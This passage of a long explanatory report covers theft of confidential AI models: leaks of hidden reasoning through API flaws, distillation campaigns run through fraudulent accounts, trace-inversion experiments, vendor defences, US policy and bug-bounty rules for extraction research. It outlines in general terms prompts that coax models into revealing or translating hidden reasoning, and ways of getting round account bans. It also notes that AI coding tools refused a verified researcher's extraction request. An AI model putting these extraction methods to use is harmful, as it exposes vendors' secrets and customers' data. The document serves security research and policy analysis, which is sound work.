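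The vendors haven't explained which part of the new evidence persuaded them. The leaked passwords strengthened the case because they showed that the attack threatened customers as well as the vendors' secrets. But the last-layer attack suggests that a working extraction can be enough, since OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs even though it exposed no user data. Like the 2026 attack, it produced a result that the vendors could check.

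This leaves researchers like Green in a difficult position. He had found the underlying weakness and recommended the right kind of fix, but he had no extraction to show. To get one, he would have needed to work out how to make a model reveal its reasoning, which vendors try hard to prevent. Two AI coding tools had already refused to help him extract confidential information, even after he verified his identity with OpenAI. Publishing the flaw eventually worked because it inspired the team that completed the attack, but it also gave the same information to anyone who wanted to exploit the flaw before the vendors fixed it.

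### Another leak in October 2026

On 26 October 2026, after the August repairs, the security company Xint disclosed another way to get reasoning out of OpenAI's API, which it called "compaction smuggling". Compaction condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue working on it. Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, reports that the flaw exposed raw reasoning traces from OpenAI's frontier models. Becker (2026), in *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling*, says that it allowed large-scale distillation. In August, Panfilov's group had warned that vendors might have to redesign compaction if they tied each block to its conversation.

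Even a block that works in only one place can leak, because the model still has to read its earlier reasoning to use it, and a customer can try to get the model to repeat that text. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's internal attacks recovered protected reasoning from earlier prompts 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. If real attackers matched the 0.2% rate, 100,000 attempts would yield about 200 traces, provided that OpenAI didn't close their accounts first. OpenAI also scans the instructions that its models send to outside tools, since a model could copy its reasoning into those.

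## How does distillation by heavy querying work, and how do vendors act against it?

A competitor can distil Heron by buying its answers through the API and training a student model on them, without exploiting any flaw in the API. Anthropic says one Chinese company had over 151 million exchanges with Claude in this way in three months of 2026. Vendors respond mainly by closing accounts and making their models' output less useful for training. Researchers disagree about how much a student model gains from such data and whether taking it is theft.

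### From a list of questions to a trained student

Wren's makers gather contract questions from public datasets and have a model write thousands of variations to use as prompts. They send these to Heron and throw out answers that are obviously wrong or cut short. Then they fine-tune Wren, which is already a working model, by training it further on the remaining answers.

During fine-tuning, the training software gives Wren a question and the beginning of Heron's answer, and checks what probability Wren assigns to the token that Heron wrote next. The penalty, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Suppose Heron wrote that a clause was "void", and Wren gave that word a 10% chance. The loss is 2.3. The software adjusts Wren's weights so that "void" becomes likelier, and if its probability rises to 50%, the loss falls to 0.69. The losses for all the tokens in an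 answer add up:

loss = −log p(token 1) − log p(token 2) − log p(token 3) − …

Over half a million answers, Wren comes to write more and more like Heron.

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match the teacher's whole probability distribution, a usage that Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. If Heron gave "void" a 60% probability and "unenforceable" 35%, the student would learn both numbers. Commercial APIs reveal too little for that, so distillers now usually train on plain text. According to the article, "synthetic data" is a better general description.

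Heron can also write tasks for a student model and grade its attempts. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts each task several times, and the training software makes the attempts that scored well more likely in future. Anthropic found prompts from the Chinese company DeepSeek that had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. A student that learns from such grades may never be trained on its teacher's own answers.

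Finally, Wren's makers test it on new questions and compare its results with Heron's. They also compare them with Wren's results from before the fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can make a model worse.

### Why reasoning traces teach more than answers

Suppose a training example reads "17 × 24 = 408". A student model that can't yet do the multiplication has to predict 408 directly from the question, and learns little except that this number goes with this question. A reasoning trace would show 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add the two. Each step is easy to predict from the previous one, and the method works for other numbers. The student also learns to write out its steps, which gives it more computation to use before it answers.

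Vendors hide reasoning traces partly to make distillation harder. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) tested whether hiding them is enough, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which gives customers an answer and a short summary of its reasoning. They trained an "inversion" model to invent a trace that would lead from the question to the answer.

They had no traces from GPT-5.4 mini to train the inversion model on, so they used R1, a DeepSeek model that shows its reasoning. They collected R1's traces for 10,000 questions and had another model condense each one into a summary resembling OpenAI's. They then trained the inversion model to reconstruct the full trace from the question, summary and answer. Next, they put another 10,000 questions to GPT-5.4 mini, which cost $173, and used the inversion model to generate a trace for each answer. They fine-tuned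 a student with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the results. The table compares this student with versions of the same model trained on other material, using tests of competition mathematics (MATH500), science and mathematics (JEEBench) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
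| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers with invented traces | 76.0% | 43.7% | 28.9% |
| R1's answers and real traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |
| *GPT-5.4 mini itself, for comparison* | 91.4% | 85.1% | 66.9% |

On MATH500, the student scored 71.2% before any of this training, 76.0% after training on invented traces, and 68.4% after training on answers only. The invented traces therefore improved its score by 4.8 points. The 7.6-point difference between the two trained versions overstates that gain because training on answers alone lowered the score.

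OpenAI's summaries were very poor training material, which fits OpenAI's own finding that student models learn more from exact traces than from summaries. The result suggests that summaries are a good defence against anyone who trains on them directly. They are a weaker defence against someone who first reconstructs traces from them.

But a distiller could have got most of this benefit without querying OpenAI. Training on R1's real traces, which anyone may collect, worked as well on JEEBench and better on programming. R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini, so the distiller had little to gain from inversion. Inversion helped more when the researchers replaced R1 with a much weaker model. The student scored 63.2% on MATH500 after training on that model's own traces, and 73.2% when the researchers used those traces only to train the inversion model. The method is therefore more useful when the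 target is far stronger than every model that shows its reasoning. In a test of scale, the student's MATH500 score rose from 67.0% with 5,000 queries to 80.8% with 15,000.

The invented traces don't have to match the teacher's. With R1 as the target, Zhang and colleagues could compare invented traces with real ones, and in some tests the student learned more from the invented ones. They suggest this is because real traces contain dead ends, while a model that already has the answer writes a trace that leads directly to it.

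### What the student does not inherit

The best student in the table, a small model trained on 10,000 answers, was still far from a copy of its teacher, GPT-5.4 mini. It scored 15 points lower than its teacher in mathematics, about half as much on JEEBench, and less than half as much on programming. Some of that gap comes from the small scale of the experiment. A company could use a bigger student and millions of examples.

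Safeguards don't carry over either, because Wren can't learn to refuse to help with a cyberattack from half a million answers about contract law that contain no such refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when its training exchanges contain very little about those subjects, because better general reasoning improves performance on almost everything. Anthropic bases this on its own research and gives no figures.

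A student also can't learn directly from answers that the teacher refuses to give. According to Anthropic, Zhipu, a Chinese company also called Z.ai, tried to distil Claude Fable's cyber abilities and gave up. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

### The campaigns that vendors have described

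In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. The prompts told Gemini to keep its "thinking content" in the same language as the user's question. Google inferred from the range of questions that the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected Gemini's reasoning traces. It doesn't name who was responsible, but says such attempts came from private companies and researchers around the world.

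Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed.

The three companies wanted different things from Claude. MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot targeted these skills too, along with data analysis and computer vision, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and to rephrase politically sensitive questions to get past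 censors. Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers.

OpenAI made similar accusations. It told a House committee in February that DeepSeek had used third-party routing services to disguise its access, according to a timeline on the blogging site DEV Community. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of September.

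By then, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It gave totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Method, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Told Claude to write out its reasoning before each answer |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges |
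| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Passed on requests from selected customers |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Recorded Claude's reasoning, then had Claude clean it up for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its users' saved sessions through Claude |

The totals cover periods too different in length to be used to rank the companies. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's rate.

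Some Moonshot customers who thought they were using its Kimi model were getting Claude's answers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or between five and six a day for each account. Because the requests came from real users, they would lack the repetitive wording that reveals many distillers. Relayed requests also contained secrets, and one that DeepSeek relayed exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Both companies accessed Claude's hidden reasoning through the replay flaw that Green had reported to Anthropic in May.

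SenseTime and MiniMax, the other two companies, used resellers. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a shell company that sold access to American models, probably to collect the conversations.

The US government has backed the accusations. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

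Some of the advisory's details don't match the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 first came out in January 2025, before GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give.

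China's public response has mostly been about American motives. In June, Reuters reported on a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation attack it had seen. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute. He calls distillation a widely used technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Chen and Zhang asked Alibaba for comment but had received none by publication. None of this addresses the fake accounts, but Anthropic's attributions rest largely on account records and request metadata that outsiders can't inspect.

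### How much the copied answers explain

The American agencies call distillation the core of the accused companies' development strategy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China likewise find in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models.

Several independent writers doubt this. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls the effect "oversold". It grants that a frontier model's output gives a student model an excellent start in learning to reason, but argues that distillation is not the main driver of Chinese progress and that Chinese companies would not be greatly harmed if it stopped. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also expects only a temporary setback. It expects independent companies to suffer most, because large ones such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty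 of their own data.

American models may also be easier to replace as teachers than they used to be. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, notes that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, and may be easier to distil from because researchers can modify them. The Cornell experiment with R1 also suggests that open-weight models can fill this role, at least for small students and a teacher of middling strength.

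The number of exchanges doesn't show how much distillation helped these companies. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are more than a hundred times the 1.2 million reasoning examples in OpenThoughts3, a public collection, but an AI agent may need dozens of exchanges for one programming task. Anthropic says its own experiments found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies took, so they probably had enough to matter. It also says that Alibaba used the data in Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't explain how it knows. To measure the effect, somebody would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers, and only the accused companies have the models and data to do that. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

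"Core" still looks too strong, because a company can't train a competitive model on another model's answers alone. It first needs a capable base model, and then a lot of reinforcement learning. But the Chinese companies spent considerable effort and money to get Claude's answers, so the data was probably valuable to them.

### How vendors use their terms

All three big American vendors forbid this kind of distillation. Google's terms prohibit distilling Gemini without permission, although Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that Google Cloud offers distillation to customers. According to KIberblick, Anthropic prohibits training any AI model on its outputs without permission. OpenAI prohibits customers from using its outputs to develop competing models.

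Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that these rules have had a perverse effect. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, legally used examples generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model. It could not legally have done the same with GPT or Claude. If Kimi was itself trained on Claude's output, as Anthropic alleges, an American company may have learned from Claude indirectly, through a Chinese model.

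Anthropic can apply an easier rule against Chinese companies, because it doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. If it can show that an account belongs to Alibaba, it can close the account without proving that anyone trained a model.

Contracts give vendors little protection against companies that never signed them. SenseTime bought conversations that intermediaries had saved, so it may have had no account for a vendor to close. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers direct attacks fairly simple to stop but these purchases much harder.

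Google warns that distillers may face takedowns and legal action. Neither Google nor Anthropic mentions having sued one.

### Detection, bans and altered answers

A single distillation prompt looks like an ordinary request. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which a bank might also send. If variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, Anthropic treats them as a campaign. It uses classifiers, programs that sort traffic into suspicious and normal, and looks for accounts with shared payment methods or coordinated timing. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could produce.

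When Anthropic is confident that requests belong to a campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. Banning accounts one at a time works poorly because resellers that Anthropic calls "hydra clusters" replace each closed account with a new one. One of these resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. So Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all of them together.

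Anthropic can also require an account's owner to prove their identity if the account appears to resell Claude or operate from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. Earlier in 2026, it tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters used most. These checks put an extra burden on honest security researchers, who may resemble attackers.

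Anthropic also shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and says that partners who had seen the same actors helped it identify some of the companies. Sharing is useful because several distillers can use the same accounts. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Other defences make the answers less useful for distillation. Claude gives customers a summary instead of its full reasoning, but distillers keep looking for prompts that reveal the full version. One company sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different trick. Nearly all failed, but the company built a larger campaign on those that worked. Another company got Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which stops new API accounts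 from editing the instructions and messages that come before a piece of reasoning. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also strengthened the isolation between its models.

The most questionable defence is to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. Google says it has real-time defences that can degrade a student model's performance, and the American agencies recommend subtly altering responses. If Heron's vendor did this to Wren's makers, they might waste months on bad data. If it mistakenly did the same to a law firm, the firm might rely on bad advice about a contract. A customer banned by mistake at least knows something is wrong and can appeal.

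Altered answers may not fool a careful distiller for long, since the agencies say Chinese companies already test the quality of the answers they receive. Altering only the visible reasoning would be safer for innocent customers, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a distiller can ignore that reasoning and generate new reasoning traces from the answers, if the answers are correct.

### What Washington has done

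By early December 2026, the US government had published warnings and Congress had proposed laws, but there was still no federal law specifically against distillation. In a mid-November student magazine article, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a House bill. She also wanted the government to add Chinese companies involved in distillation to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. According to Zhou, as of October the government had not listed anyone over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it.

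It isn't clear that a listing would help much. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Zhipu is already on the list, and Anthropic says Zhipu still ran its campaign against Claude, rotating through 273 fraudulent accounts. A listing doesn't stop a company from getting access under false names. Sanctions could still hurt the company in other ways, such as by cutting off its chip supply.

A second House bill would rely on voluntary measures. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), the AI Cyber Defense Act would have NIST write standards for preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing around open models, which may be the hardest part. Pat Harrigan, one of the sponsors, fears that Chinese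 companies will stay six to twelve months behind American ones at 5 to 10% of the cost, then overtake them when the money runs out.

Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. The joint House report of 20 November recommends sharing more threat information and penalizing "illicit extraction". Martindale reports that China warned in September of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

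### Is it theft?

Google Threat Intelligence Group calls distillation without permission a form of intellectual property theft. The vendors argue that they spent heavily to develop abilities that a distiller then acquires for a fraction of the cost, in violation of terms it had accepted. Harrigan says this rewards stealing over innovation.

Critics reply that the vendors did much the same to others. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's position "somewhat loaded" because Google built its own model from material scraped from the internet without permission. Johnson notes that writers, artists and media organisations are suing American AI companies over such training.

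Google has also been accused of distillation. According to Ars Technica, *The Information* reported in 2023 that the team behind Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had used ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on a public website. Jacob Devlin, a senior Google researcher, warned that this broke OpenAI's terms, then resigned and joined OpenAI. Google denied the accusation but reportedly stopped using the data.

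Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, objects to the phrase "distillation attack". *The Distillation Panic* (bayesiansapien, 2026) summarises his argument that the phrase confuses a standard technique that every AI company uses with the abuse of an API through jailbreaks and false identities. He worries that this confusion is leading Congress towards measures that would harm American companies building on Chinese models.

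Lambert's distinction is a good one. Some of what Anthropic describes is clearly theft, such as using stolen credit cards and API keys, and it would be just as serious if the thieves hadn't used Claude for distillation. Moonshot and DeepSeek also seem to have deceived their own customers. The training itself is harder to call theft. If Wren's makers opened an account in their own name and paid for every answer, they would have broken a promise to Heron's vendor, but the vendor would still have its model and would have been paid. The vendor could reasonably object that it never agreed to sell them the means to build a competitor at that price, though many of the people whose writing Heron was trained on could make the same objection to the vendor.

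## Which borderline findings would qualify, and what testing is permitted?

Only one of the seven borderline findings, a leak of another customer's fine-tuned weights, would clearly qualify with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Whether the other six qualify depends on a few words that the vendors mostly leave undefined. It is also unclear what testing is permitted, because OpenAI and Microsoft forbid model extraction in some documents and offer to pay for reports of it in others.

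### Seven imagined reports

Suppose each of the three vendors owns a confidential model like Heron, and a researcher finds a new way to learn something about it. The method has to be new because repeating a published attack might not earn a bounty. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, for example, excludes publicly disclosed flaws known to the wider security community.

No vendor has ruled on these cases. The verdicts below are interpretations of each programme's published wording or, for Google's AI programme, of press accounts of it.

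| Finding | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron's width, and nothing else | Probably not: a width isn't a "parameter" | Possibly: it is part of the "architecture" | Probably: "proprietary information" |
| Its numerical precision, and nothing else | Probably not: same reason | Doubtful: may not count as "architecture" | Doubtful: may not involve a "vulnerability" |
| The last layer, up to an unknown linear transformation | Probably not: not "complete" | Probably: "weights", if the accuracy is "sufficient" | Probably: "proprietary information" |
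| Another customer's fine-tuned weights | Yes: "sensitive user data" | Yes: ordinary "information disclosure" | Yes: data "beyond authorized permissions" |
| The full hidden reasoning for one query | Probably not: no matching category | Probably not: no matching category | Yes: "proprietary information related to reasoning" |
| A student that matches Heron on a benchmark | No: no "parameters" taken | Probably not: not "functionally equivalent" | No: no "proprietary information" exposed |
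| A way to run thousands of accounts past automation checks | Possibly: if it could cause "significant harm" | Probably not: no matching category | Yes: "bypassing anti-automation controls" |

Microsoft's Copilot bounty page, revised in October 2026, lists the award amounts that Microsoft's severity classification omits. Inferential information disclosure, the category that includes model theft, pays up to $8,000 for a Critical flaw and $4,000 for an Important one. Ordinary information disclosure pays up to $12,000. An incomplete report earns a tenth of these amounts, where "incomplete" refers to the report rather than the stolen weights. Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, so a researcher who extracts part of the model behind Copilot has to determine whose model it is before reporting the flaw.

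### "Exact" and "complete"

The last layer is the hardest case. The researcher has recovered W · G, where W is Heron's true last layer and G is an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix that she can't determine from the logits. Google's 2023 criteria required "exact" weights. Press accounts of the 2025 programme don't repeat the word, but the old standard may still influence a panel.

A strict panel could reject her finding because hardly any of her numbers match the stored ones, but the same test would reject some perfect thefts. If a thief copied all of Heron's files and then shuffled the neurons within each layer, keeping their connections intact, most of the numbers would be in the wrong places. The model would still work as before, and nobody would call the theft inexact. "Exact" therefore has to allow at least some changes that don't affect the answers.

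G is harder to disregard than a shuffle because it mixes the numbers in each row together. That is harmless only if the earlier layers change to match, and the researcher doesn't have those layers. G also contains about 67 million unknown numbers, equal to 8% of the 819 million in the layer. She has learned which lists of logits Heron can produce, but not the weights that produce them, so her finding probably isn't "exact". A working copy of the whole model should count as exact, even if its weights differed from Heron's by symmetries of this kind.

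Rounding is a separate problem, because Carlini and colleagues' copy of Ada's last layer still contained small errors even after they used the true weights to remove G. Google's 2023 criteria do not specify how much error is acceptable. If Google allowed none, hardly any attack through an API could qualify.

"Complete" most naturally means all the parameters, and the last layer is a little over 1% of Heron. Taken literally, though, the word would also exclude a theft of everything except the last layer. A sensible panel would pay for that report, because the thief would have almost 99% of the weights and could train a replacement for the rest. "Complete" may therefore mean something closer to "enough to use", which would still exclude the last layer on its own.

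VPNHub paraphrases Google's wording as "complete, detailed, and confidential model parameters", adding the word "detailed", which slightly weakens the case of a researcher who has recovered only a model's width. Her best argument is that *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* describes the programme as covering flaws that "could allow" the theft of such parameters, so recovering one layer might qualify as a first step towards recovering the rest. She would have to show that her method reaches deeper layers, which Carlini and colleagues doubted theirs could do.

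### What decides the other cases

Microsoft's definition of model theft covers the "architecture or weights" and doesn't require either to be complete. A researcher can be certain that Heron's width is 8,192, so her accuracy is surely "sufficient". If Microsoft classes the architecture as confidential, a literal reader would rate the discovery of this one number Critical, the same rating as theft of the whole model. Microsoft has grounds to refuse, because it wants flaws with a "direct and demonstrable impact on the security of our customers", and a competitor's better guess at Heron's size hardly affects those customers.

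OpenAI probably considers a model's width proprietary, but SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's safety programme is for flaws that could lead to material harm, so even an accepted report might earn little. The case for numerical precision is weaker. If the researcher worked it out from 20 ordinary logprobs, OpenAI could reply that the API had behaved as designed. It is also debatable whether the number format is part of a network's architecture, since the same network can run in several formats.

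Another customer's fine-tuned weights are much easier to report, because the researcher can describe them as leaked customer data without discussing exactness. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* are meant to cover any cloud product that handles "reasonably sensitive user data". OpenAI's category for its own proprietary information fits these weights poorly, but its Security Bug Bounty accepts flaws that give access to other people's data.

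A researcher who reports hidden reasoning has to show that the text is genuine, because a model asked for its reasoning may invent some. She can compare the text's length with the number of reasoning tokens she was billed for, as Panfilov's group did, though a match on one query is weak evidence. OpenAI may be able to check the text against the original. The safety programme is the better place to report it, since the security programme's original rules, as TechTarget quotes them, excluded the content of model responses unless it had a "directly verifiable security impact".

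Neither Microsoft nor Google has a category for reasoning traces, but both accept reports of leaked user data, so a trace containing another user's confidential document could qualify.

The student's benchmark score does little to prove functional equivalence. If Heron and Wren each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, they could still disagree on 20, because each may fail a different ten. OpenAI's services agreement gives customers ownership of the outputs they receive, although it restricts using them to train rival models.

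Only OpenAI has a separate category for evading automation checks. Google's abuse rules accept design flaws that could lead to significant harm, and Google's panel looks mainly at harm to users, so the researcher would make a stronger case by showing how spammers, rather than distillers, could use the accounts.

### Contracts that forbid what a bounty rewards

OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement for businesses and developers bans reverse engineering, which it defines to include "model extraction or stealing attacks". Customers also may not bypass rate limits, or extract data except as the service permits. OpenAI's terms for teachers forbid collecting data or output automatically.

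The agreement makes no exception for bounty research, so a researcher who computes Heron's width and reports it as leaked proprietary information may have breached her contract. OpenAI could suspend her account and claim indirect damages such as lost profits, which the agreement normally rules out but allows against customers who break these restrictions. Her total liability is normally capped at what she paid in the previous 12 months, but the cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, and OpenAI could argue that a deliberate attack qualifies. It would be foolish to sue someone who had reported a flaw in good faith, but she needs more protection than this contract gives her.

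A safe harbour is supposed to provide that protection.

| Vendor | Promise to researchers | Rule that could forbid extraction | Which prevails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, terms of November 2026 | No legal action over "accidental or good faith violations" | Testers may not extract "model architectures" or "model weights" without permission | Bounty terms override "certain restrictions" in site policies; unclear for the testing rules |
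| OpenAI, agreement of May 2025 and bounty rules of 2023 | A safe harbour, which researchers lose if they use extortion | No "model extraction or stealing attacks" | The agreement doesn't settle it |
| Google, abuse rules of March 2025 | None in these rules | Testing "must not violate any law" | Not stated |

OpenAI's agreement ranks the order form first, followed by terms for particular services, the agreement itself and OpenAI's policies. The bounty rules aren't on this list, so a researcher has to look in those rules for a waiver of the contract. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that OpenAI would deny safe harbour to anyone who used extortion or threats, which implies that others could have it.

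Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* are much clearer. Microsoft treats research that follows its bounty policy as "authorized" under US anti-hacking and copyright law. For that research, it also waives conflicting restrictions in certain other site policies.

However, the waiver may not help with model theft. Microsoft's testing rules, which are part of the bounty terms, list model architectures and weights among the data that testers may not extract. This apparently conflicts with Microsoft's reward of up to $8,000 for a way to infer weights. The most sensible reading is that the ban covers stored data that a tester has no right to open, not weights computed from ordinary answers, since the reward would otherwise make little sense. A researcher could also point out that a product's own bounty terms prevail over the general ones, but according to the Copilot page, the testing rules apply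 there too.

Microsoft can't make promises on behalf of anyone else. If OpenAI owns the model behind a Microsoft product, a researcher who extracts part of it may get no bounty from Microsoft and has no protection from a claim by OpenAI.

### Asking first and stopping early

The safest course is to ask for permission in writing. OpenAI says its disclosure policy explains how to request authorisation for testing. Microsoft decides for itself whether a violation was in good faith, and treats contacting it beforehand as a significant factor. Carlini and colleagues had good reason to ask OpenAI before their attack, because OpenAI's November 2023 business terms already prohibited model extraction.

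Permission matters most for attacks that need many queries. Microsoft prohibits automated testing that generates "excessive traffic" but gives no number. Finding Heron's width with the five-logprob method of 2024 would take about 17 million queries, or 12 days at 1,000 a minute. The researcher could finish sooner by spreading the work over 50 accounts, but she might then be evading rate limits, and her traffic would look like a distillation campaign.

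She can show the principle with far fewer queries by reconstructing all the logits for one prompt, which would take about 25,000 queries, or 25 minutes at the same rate. She could then run the full attack on an open-weight model on her own computer and ask the vendor for permission to repeat it on Heron. To prove that fine-tuned weights leak between customers, she can open two accounts, fine-tune a model in one and try to read its weights from the other. Microsoft encourages this kind of test. A handful of her own accounts, rather than thousands, should be enough to show that an automation check fails.

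Microsoft requires testers to report a flaw as soon as they identify it, and bans any use of it beyond an initial proof of concept. This can leave a researcher in Green's position, with a real weakness but no persuasive harm to show. Microsoft's terms partly make up for this, because it may pay a partial bounty for a report without a working exploit and may add to it if the researcher supplies one within 90 days. The researcher could use some of that time to get permission to build the exploit.

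If testers accidentally reach data they have no right to access, Microsoft tells them to stop, report it, delete the data and confirm the deletion in their report. According to BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, OpenAI's 2023 rules were similar and explicitly covered OpenAI's own confidential data. SecurityWeek says OpenAI's newer safety programme follows the security programme's rules with some additions, so the rule on accidental access probably applies to reasoning traces as well.

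Deleting extracted weights right away can make them hard to verify, so a researcher would be wise to agree in advance to delete them only after the vendor has checked them, as happened in the last-layer study. For reasoning traces, she should use only her own conversations. Microsoft forbids retrieving other people's credentials even if they have already leaked publicly, so decoding strangers' published logs, as Panfilov's group did, would be risky under its rules.

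A researcher who imposes a publication deadline on Microsoft, even the customary 90 days, also forfeits the bounty. Microsoft wants researchers to withhold exploit details for 30 days after the fix. OpenAI's 2023 rules required researchers to wait for authorisation before publishing, and the company aimed to give it within 90 days.

### Legal protection beyond the vendors' promises

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits access to a computer "without authorization" and has no exemption for research. How it applies to attacks on AI models is still unsettled. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 to decline cases against good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing for breach of contract, which is probably the greater risk for someone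 who computes a model's weights through a paid account.

Some recent proposals call for vendors to fill this gap themselves. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, offer legal language that developers can adopt. They warn that many researchers now keep flaws to themselves or tell only one developer. That would be a problem with an attack like the last-layer one, which worked on more than one company's models. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) finds that even some bug bounties have terms that forbid the research they are meant to encourage.

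HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties, launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the safe harbor was meant to extend earlier protections, including the Justice Department's policy, to AI. It protects researchers only from vendors that adopt it, and HackerOne lets each programme define its own scope. Adoption would therefore reduce the risk of a lawsuit for a researcher who had obtained one layer of Heron, but it would not make the finding eligible for a reward.

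Researchers who depend on an account need protection from suspension as well as from lawsuits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that a safe harbour should stop vendors from suspending researchers for legitimate testing. Microsoft's safe harbour doesn't promise this, and in its testing rules Microsoft reserves the right to respond to anything that looks malicious, whatever the intent. The paper's proposed safe harbour would protect only researchers who don't exfiltrate sensitive information. That condition is reasonable for most security research but awkward for parameter extraction, because the parameters that prove the finding are themselves sensitive information.

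State legislation is unlikely to help soon. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined bills on frontier AI and found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research. The bills regulate developers, but they could affect research indirectly. Michigan's bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model", and a cautious developer might respond by making its models refuse more security work.

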